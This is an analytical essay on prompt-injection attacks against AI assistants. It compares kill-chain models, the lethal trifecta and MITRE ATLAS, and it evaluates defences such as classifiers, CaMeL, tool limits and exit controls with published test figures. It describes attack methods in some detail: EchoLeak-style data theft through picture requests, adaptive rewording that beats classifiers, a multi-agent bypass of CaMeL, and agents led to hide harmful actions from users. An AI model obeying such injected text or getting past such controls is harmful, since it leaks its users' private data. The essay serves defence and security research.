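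Lockheed Martin's 2011 matrix of defensive actions has no entries for denying or disrupting the theft itself, and those are the cells that matter most for assistants. The gap was tolerable in 2011 because defenders expected several earlier chances to stop an intrusion. They get far fewer when an attack goes from entry to theft within one answer.

Attacks that wait are only a partial exception, because once a question sets one off, the theft can be just as quick.

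### What survives of the 2011 argument

Hutchins and colleagues claimed that a single mitigation breaks the chain. With assistants, this is still true of a control that the attack can't avoid and that works the same way every time. The examples they gave, such as a patch or a blocked address, were of this type, as was the approved list of domains in the Silent Egress experiment.

A filter that judges whether text looks hostile doesn't break the chain in the sense that the 2011 paper meant, because an attacker who keeps trying will probably get past it. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". The model may still not act on the attempts that get through.

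Even a reliable control protects only the route it covers, and the data stolen in the Reprompt attack didn't leave through the browser. Defenders therefore need one dependable mitigation for each route out, which is more work than relying on a single control.

The argument about repetition still applies to assistants, but the repetition has a different source. An attacker can easily change the wording and the server but can't add features to the product, so attacks keep using the same ways in and out, as they did with Copilot. Different researchers built EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so the repetition came from the product's weakness rather than from one intruder's habits, which explained it in Lockheed's cases.

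With AI assistants, the vendor is better placed than the victim to learn from attacks. Lockheed's team learned from emails that arrived at its own gateway, whereas a company using Copilot may never see the malicious text or the request that sent its data out. Even a vendor benefits from seeing repeated attacks only if it looks for the general flaw. Microsoft received the researchers' reports, yet SearchLeak still worked through Bing a year after EchoLeak had exposed the same weakness in Teams.

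MITRE (2026), the organisation behind ATT&CK, now updates its catalogue of attacks on AI systems every month and has started issuing rapid reports on major incidents. Defenders can use the catalogue and reports to learn from attacks on other companies, which Lockheed's method also required.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, consists of three conditions rather than stages: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Data theft requires all three at once, but they can arise in any order.

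Willison himself applied the idea to EchoLeak. Copilot could read the victim's mail, chats and files, it also read email from strangers, and its answers could make a browser send a request. Removing any one of these would stop the theft. An employee who knows nothing about jailbreaks or content security policies could follow this reasoning, even before anyone had designed an attack.

The idea is especially useful for people who connect tools to an assistant themselves. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all three conditions. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could create pull requests that carried the private material out. He notes that vendors usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route the data took out, but nobody does this for users who combine tools themselves. He advises those users to avoid combining the three conditions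 at all.

EchoLeak also shows how the test can go wrong. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links and a policy that blocked unknown servers. A careful reviewer at the end of 2024 might have concluded that Copilot couldn't communicate with outsiders, so only two of the three conditions held. The researchers showed that the third did too. The test is simple, but finding out whether a product has any way to send data out can take months.

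The trifecta covers data theft but not other harm. Neither ZombieAgent's false medical history nor the calendar invitation that opened someone's windows required a way to send data out.

It also assumes that the attacker works through hostile text, which isn't always true. MITRE's catalogue *ATLAS* (2026) records a theft from September 2025 in which someone published a tool called postmark-mcp that posed as the email service Postmark. Early versions worked properly, and the tool reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. Then a new version secretly copied the attacker into every email that an assistant sent with it. The assistant was doing what its user had asked. Blocking it from reading strangers' text would not have prevented the theft, and the promptware chain doesn't apply either, because the attack used no prompt.

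### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) sorts attacks into tactics and techniques, as ATT&CK does. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it.

MITRE displays the tactics in order from reconnaissance to impact, but doesn't require an attack to follow that order. A technique can serve several tactics. MITRE lists the misuse of an agent's tools under execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement, and jailbreaking under both privilege escalation and defense evasion. An analyst who disagrees with Brodt and colleagues that jailbreaking is a gain in privilege can therefore label it defense evasion.

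By MITRE's definitions, EchoLeak involves nine of the 16 tactics:

| Event in EchoLeak | Lethal trifecta | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use Copilot to learn how it behaves | – | Reconnaissance, AI model access |
| They write the email | – | Resource development |
| The injection classifier fails to recognise it | – | Defense evasion |
| The email arrives and waits in the mailbox | – | Initial access, persistence |
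| Copilot reads the email and follows it | Untrusted content | Execution |
| Copilot picks out confidential material | Private data | Collection |
| A request for a picture carries the material out | External communication | Exfiltration |

This approach includes the researchers' months of preparation, which the promptware chain leaves out. It can also describe an email that persists before the model has read it, because it doesn't require persistence to follow another stage.

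Some labels from traditional intrusions fit attacks on assistants badly. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue files prompt injection under execution, which MITRE defines as running malicious code, but Copilot ran no malicious code when it read an email. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* also describes injection as a possible way to gain initial access, which is where Brodt and colleagues put it. Both ATLAS and the promptware chain seem to have this problem because they borrowed terms from an older kind of attack.

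The more serious limitation is that a defender can't tell from the list of nine tactics which ones the attack depended on. If Microsoft had had no classifier, the attacker wouldn't have needed to evade it, and the theft would still have worked. The attack did require all three conditions of the trifecta. The list also doesn't show that the link filter and the content security policy were successive barriers to sending data out.

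MITRE itself puts techniques in sequence when it wants to know where to intervene. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) studied attacks on OpenClaw, a system for running personal AI agents. Its analysts matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, mapped the order in which the attacks used them, and identified "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers relied. This is a good argument for stage models, because finding a chokepoint requires knowing which techniques lead to which. It is also an argument for deriving the sequence from the attack being studied instead of starting with seven fixed stages.

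ATLAS shows how strong its evidence is more clearly than Brodt and colleagues' promptware paper does. Kodem complained that the paper mixes research with press reports and blog posts without grading them. MITRE labels each ATLAS case as an incident or an exercise, and each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. A company can therefore quickly tell the postmark-mcp theft from laboratory demonstrations, which is hard to do with the paper's table of 36 attacks.

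### The objection that the chain explains nothing

McHugh calls the promptware kill chain "an operational view, not a second anatomy". The chain describes what an attack does over time, while his own scheme divides the hostile text into components. These include the harmless-looking document that carries the instruction, whatever hides the instruction, and the part that makes the model treat what follows as a new order. Two attacks could go through the same promptware stages and differ in every one of these components.

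A related objection is that the stages of a kill chain don't explain why injection works. The "initial access" stage covers hostile text entering the context window, but not why a model would follow instructions in a stranger's email. This happens because the model receives everything as one stream of tokens. Anyone who understands that can predict that an image, a tool's description or a calendar title will also work as a way in, without waiting for an example of each.

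The objection that the stages leave out the cause is correct, but a kill chain can be useful without explaining it. Brodt and colleagues do name the cause in their comparison with older attacks, where they list the failure to separate instructions from input. Lockheed's chain didn't explain why PowerPoint had a flaw, but it still helped to stop the third email. McHugh's components have the same limitation, because they describe what an injection is made of, and he calls his model descriptive.

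Brodt and colleagues argue that the chain shows that many incidents filed as prompt injection had several steps, helps companies assess risk, gives AI researchers and security teams a common vocabulary, and encourages defences at every stage. The last of these benefits seems the most solid. A company that thinks only about why injection works may put all its effort into the model. The chain directs attention to saved memories and outgoing messages, which the company can control even when the model fails.

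Brodt and colleagues are partly right that an application open to injection is less dangerous if it lacks persistence, ways to spread and powerful actions, but the powerful actions matter most. HashJack had only two stages and could still steal data from a browser that acted for its user, so a company that ranked its products by the number of stages an attacker could reach might get the order wrong.

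The claim that the model provides a common vocabulary is the weakest, since a security team that reads "reconnaissance" or "privilege escalation" in the usual sense will misunderstand the model. Kodem objected that the first version ignored how attackers choose and study their targets. The revision added reconnaissance, but used the term for the malicious prompt's search from inside the assistant, so Kodem's objection still stands.

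Kodem also doubted that two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and some evidence supports this. Brodt and colleagues record SpAIware's privilege escalation as an override of ChatGPT's instructions, while McHugh records it as abuse of abilities ChatGPT already had. The promptware paper is also internally inconsistent, counting five attacks with persistence in 2024 in one passage and six in another.

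McHugh partly solves this with rules for choosing between labels. For example, a phrase counts as an alignment bypass only if it changes what the model would refuse. He still expects analysts to differ, especially over where one of an attacker's goals ends and the next begins. Neither paper reports having two people label the same attacks independently. The 36 attacks in Brodt and colleagues' table would be an obvious set for such a test.

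## Where defenders can break the chain

Analysts can disagree about what to call a step in an attack and still agree on a control that would have stopped it. Brodt and colleagues review such controls in the promptware paper and sort them into 21 classes by the stage each one mainly addresses.

### How the promptware paper rates defences

Brodt and colleagues classify each defence as prevention (ruling an attack out), mitigation (making it less likely to work) or remediation (limiting the damage afterwards). They also record whether the defence sits in the model, in software that inspects the model's inputs and outputs, in the application's design, or outside the application. They judge how much it restricts the product, how hard it is to install and how much upkeep it needs. A filter on incoming text, for example, restricts little and is easy to add, but someone has to keep updating it as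 attackers find new wordings.

The paper lists seven classes of defense for actions on objective, three each for lateral movement and command and control, and none for reconnaissance. According to the paper, these four stages have had far less attention than initial access and privilege escalation. That seems wrong for actions on objective, since the paper lists only five classes for privilege escalation and three for initial access.

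The gap at reconnaissance is less serious than it looks, because attacks rarely include that stage and any limit on an assistant's tools also limits what an attacker can discover through a hostile prompt. Lateral movement is far more common and a bigger worry. Two of the three classes of defense against it restrict only movement between applications on one device, so the only defense against spread between users is to search for copied text, as the Morris II detector does.

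Brodt and colleagues' main conclusion is that strong prevention makes an assistant less usable. They class only two kinds of defense as purely preventive: keeping instructions apart from data, and running the assistant's actions in an isolated environment. They judge that both restrict the product heavily. A third kind, rules about what the assistant may do, can be preventive if the rules are strict, and its effect on usability depends on the rules. The conclusion therefore rests on very few kinds of defense and on reasoning about each, without measurements. Other researchers have since measured some of these effects on usability.

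### Classifiers, and attackers who adapt

A company can lower the score at which a classifier blocks a text, which catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine messages.

Researchers often test defences like this on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests reveal little about how a defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and tailored an attack to each. Typically, a program repeatedly generated hostile texts, scored the results and revised the best ones. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Of the four classifiers tested, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

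The program had the advantage of seeing the classifier's score after each attempt, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant can't do. But an attacker could buy the same product and practise on it. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while contestants in a public competition collectively succeeded on every test in that subset. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one limited part of a defence, because they use few resources and stop unsophisticated attacks.

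*AgentDojo* is the usual fixed test for assistants that use tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 35 goals for an attacker. Meta SecAlign, which did much worse on the LLMail-Inject emails than on standard tests, did worst of all against an attack fitted to it:

| Test of Meta SecAlign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attacks | About 2% |
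| AgentDyn, a newer test with tasks that change as the agent works | 9% |
| Emails from the LLMail-Inject contest, replayed | 32% |
| Automated search fitted to the model | 96% |

The second figure comes from *AgentDyn* (2026), which also found that the model completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53% on the newer test. The four tests use different tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar study in which adaptive attackers got past all eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

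Newer models resist human attackers better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and usually hide it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew which tool call they needed, so their task was easier than a real theft would be.

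Reflection, an AI developer, says in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the organisers had repeated the competition through August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a bug bounty that pays people to attack complete agent products. The bounty's results would be more useful to a buyer than the competition's, because they would also reflect a product's other controls.

Classifiers can also interfere with an agent's work more than Brodt and colleagues' low cost rating suggests. In a small test in *CT0* (2026), one guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A fixed text pattern stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. Buyers need to know both how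 many attacks a guard stops and how many tasks the agent still completes.

### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the software around it. The best-known attempt to do this is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025.

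*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One model reads only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the address, the program calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the first model never reads. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, that instruction can't add a step, because the program was written before either model read the email.

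The email could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison, who proposed the two-model design in 2023, credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw. To address it, CaMeL tracks where every value came from, including that the address came from an email. A policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, so if the address isn't on the trusted list, the software prompts the user. This comes close to what Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare, since the program keeps track of whose authority lies behind each part of a request.

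A summary is harder to protect. If the second model reads a stranger's email together with a confidential contract, the email can influence the summary, including the address of any picture in it. The program's steps would be unchanged, but the browser could still send out contract data when it loaded the picture to display the answer. An application using CaMeL therefore has to apply its policies to displayed answers as well as to tool calls.

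The cost in completed tasks has varied with the set-up:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo and completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.
- In *Kairos* (2026), with CaMeL's policies switched on, 0.4% of attacks worked and the agent completed 37% of tasks while under attack.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 18 of 48 tasks completed once the policies were on.

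These papers each propose a rival system that did better on tasks, so the researchers had little reason to optimize CaMeL. Still, CaMeL completed between 30% and 38% of tasks in three separate attempts.

Some of the loss is unavoidable because some tasks require what the policy forbids. For example, a user may want to write to an address that appears only in a stranger's email. *The LLMbda Calculus* recommends "endorsement", a programmed step that can raise the trust level of a particular piece of untrusted data after checking it. Endorsement let the paper's own system complete some of the lost tasks, but made it somewhat less secure.

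CaMeL reduces task completion less when it runs without policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested this setup in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with five models on a set of multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, which is easier for models that program better. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, which is extra work for whoever sets up the system.

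They then found a way around CaMeL. In their test, three agents each ran it, and the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The agent in charge put the database summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker. Each agent had protected its plan from the data it read itself, but not from data that arrived inside another agent's request.

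Their repair passes data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner never reads. On a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for several agents, 12.9% of attacks worked without CaMeL, 0.2% worked when each agent ran it separately, and none worked with the repair. The attacks were set in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defence, so the zero is weak evidence by itself. A better reason for confidence is that the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their 12 targets, and their method of rewording an attack until it works would not add a step to a program the software had already fixed.

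### Checks on what enters memory

A planted memory can bypass many of these defenses because the assistant later treats it as the user's own preference. NVIDIA advises cleaning content before saving it, and an application can also ask the user to confirm it. Brodt and colleagues rate confirmation as moderately inconvenient but easy to maintain.

A confirmation helps only if the user sees the exact text and where it came from. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or made the screen show something different from what the software then did. The application should therefore write the request, not the model. It could also track sources as CaMeL does, so that it saves "prefers window seats" without asking if the user typed it, but asks before saving anything after the assistant has opened a stranger's file.

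A mailbox can't work like this, since it exists to store what strangers send. For stored documents, Brodt and colleagues also suggest filtering content before it reaches the model and searching safety-critical instructions in a separate index, so that ordinary documents can't displace them. Another measure they describe is resetting the system at intervals, which removes whatever an attacker has left but interrupts the user's work.

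There is little evidence that any of these defenses work. Dziemian and colleagues gave each attacker a single turn, and the AgentDojo results above cover only one task at a time, so neither would detect an instruction that takes effect in a later conversation.

### Limits on tools

The software around the model can refuse a tool call even when the model has accepted the attacker's instructions. The simplest limit is to give the assistant only the tools it needs. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need to send it, and a calendar connector doesn't need full administrator rights, which Errico gives as an example of careless set-up.

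Blunt limits can stop attacks but leave an agent unable to do most of its work. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that took tools away from the agent stopped all 576 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks, but task completion fell from 86.6% with no defence to 25%. The paper's own, more selective defence let through three attacks, all password changes, and completed 79.7% of tasks. The researchers also found that part of this defence identified an action's destination by looking for field names such as "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients". EchoLeak got past Microsoft's link filter through a similar oversight.

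Progent, which restricts an agent's tool privileges, falls between these extremes. In the *Kairos* comparison, 5.4% of attacks got past it, and the agent completed 70% of tasks while under attack, nearly twice CaMeL's share. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 researchers openly accept this tradeoff. Their designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks so that it can do a few safely.

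TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends checking every tool call against what the logged-in user is allowed to do. This is sensible but wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was allowed to read everything Copilot read. It also recommends having a person approve every data export, which is a much better defense against theft. But Errico points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and that people facing so many requests start approving them without reading them. A company should therefore require approval only for rare actions, such as the first message to an address the user has never written to.

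### Closing the exits

An attacker who has got past every other control still needs a way to send the data out, so defenders can inspect outgoing data or restrict where it goes.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) make the case for inspecting a model's answers in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defences in Large Language Models*. They hid three secrets in a system prompt and built an automated attacker that posed as the user and improved its questions over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts. Every defence that relied on a model, such as warnings in the prompt or a classifier on the input, failed within 300 rounds. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attempts.

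That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter checked for much the same thing that the researchers counted as a leak. They counted one when an answer contained a secret, or at least seven consecutive words from the prompt, letter for letter. An answer with the secret spelled backwards could have passed the filter and scored as no leak. Several of the researchers also work for a company that sells tests of such defences, and the paper recommends its product. A similar filter would be weaker still for an email assistant, because the software has no list of the secrets and any sentence in the mailbox might be one.

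Every defence that Deep and colleagues tested, other than the output filter, failed on its own. When they combined all of these defences without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked fragments, and none leaked a secret. Combining imperfect controls did help, at least over that many attempts.

Blocking requests to unknown servers avoids the problem of disguised data, because the rule doesn't depend on what a request contains. Its protection depends on which servers are permitted, as the Copilot leaks showed. A strict version would load no outside pictures, show the full address of every link before the user follows it, and permit no service that forwards requests elsewhere. Brodt and colleagues have no separate class for controls on links and pictures, although limits on what an isolated environment can send out come close.

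Defenses include canary tokens, unique strings that a company plants among its confidential data so that software can raise an alarm if one leaves. They place no burden on users, but they reveal a theft only after it has happened, and an assistant that rewords a document might leave the token out.

### Multiplying the stages

Some simple arithmetic shows why the exit matters so much. Suppose an attacker emails an assistant in the hope of stealing a contract, and each step has the following chance of working if the previous ones have worked. (These figures are invented.)

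| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the email | 0.5 |
| The model follows the instructions | 0.1 |
| The contract is within the assistant's reach | 0.8 |
| The data gets out | 0.3 |

One email succeeds with a chance of

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.012

or 1.2%. If the attacker sends 200 emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

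Improving the defences changes this as follows:

| Change | One email | 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 91% |
| Halve the chance at any one step | 0.6% | 70% |
| Close the exit completely | 0 | 0 |
| Close that exit but miss another with a chance of 0.05 | 0.2% | 33% |

Halving the chance that a step succeeds has the same effect whichever step it is. The attacker has to send about twice as many emails for the same chance of success, which takes almost no extra effort. To bring the attacker's chance of success over 200 emails below 5%, the company would have to make each email about 47 times less likely to work. The last row is more realistic than the one above it because products usually have more than one way for data to get out.

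The calculation goes wrong if a company tests each control separately and multiplies the results. In the LLMail-Inject contest, emails that escaped detection were also much less likely to make the assistant act, which helped the defenders. The opposite could happen if a company used the same model as its classifier and its assistant, since a text that fooled one might well fool the other.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Some set-ups probably resist almost every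 attempt, while others fail after a few.

Suppose the 1.2% in the invented example is an average, because 12% of the emails succeed against one assistant in ten and none succeed against the rest. An attacker who sends all 200 emails to one company then has only about a 10% chance of success. If they send one email to each of 200 companies, the chance is 91% again. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in their competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts, as one would expect when many people attack many targets.

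Attackers also learn, so a company that estimates its risk from early attempts can put it far too low. In tests by Deep and colleagues, the automated attacker made almost no progress for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then extracted nearly everything in a single round.

### Detect, deny and disrupt for an email assistant

Defenders can fill in Lockheed's table of defences for an assistant that reads a worker's mail and can search the company's files. Denying a step means keeping it from starting, and disrupting it means stopping it partway. The table adds a row for the model following the instructions, a step the promptware chain lacks.

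| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Classifier on incoming mail | Leave outside email out of searches of company files | Reword outside text before the model reads it |
| Model follows the instructions | Compare each tool call with the user's request | Fix the plan before the model reads any email | Stop the task at the first call that doesn't match |
| Privilege escalation | Log refusals followed by compliance | Give the assistant no powers that only its refusals protect | Ask the user before a sensitive action |
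| Reconnaissance | Log unusual runs of searches | Open only the folders the request needs | Cap the number of searches per request |
| Persistence | Show each memory with its source | Save nothing after the assistant has read outside text | Delete the email and every memory that came from it |
| Command and control | Look for repeated visits to one outside page | Allow no web browsing while handling mail | End the session and clear its instructions |
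| Lateral movement | Compare outgoing drafts with incoming mail | Let the assistant draft but not send | Hold drafts that repeat outside text |
| Actions on objective | Canary tokens in confidential files | Load no outside pictures and permit no forwarding services | Hold any message that contains internal data until the user approves it |

Most defences in the "detect" column depend on judging text or behaviour, so an attacker who adapts may get past them. The "deny" column is mostly fixed rules, but these also remove features that people buy assistants for, such as using both a customer's email and the company's files to answer a question. A company could apply the rules only when all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are present.

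Customers of a product such as Copilot can't fill in most of these cells themselves. They can choose some settings, such as whether the assistant uses outside email, and ask the vendor what it does about the other cells. If they can ask about only one, it should be the last cell under "deny", because every theft has to get the data out. Defenses in that cell don't stop an email from making the assistant misreport a contract's terms, because that attack doesn't need to send data out.
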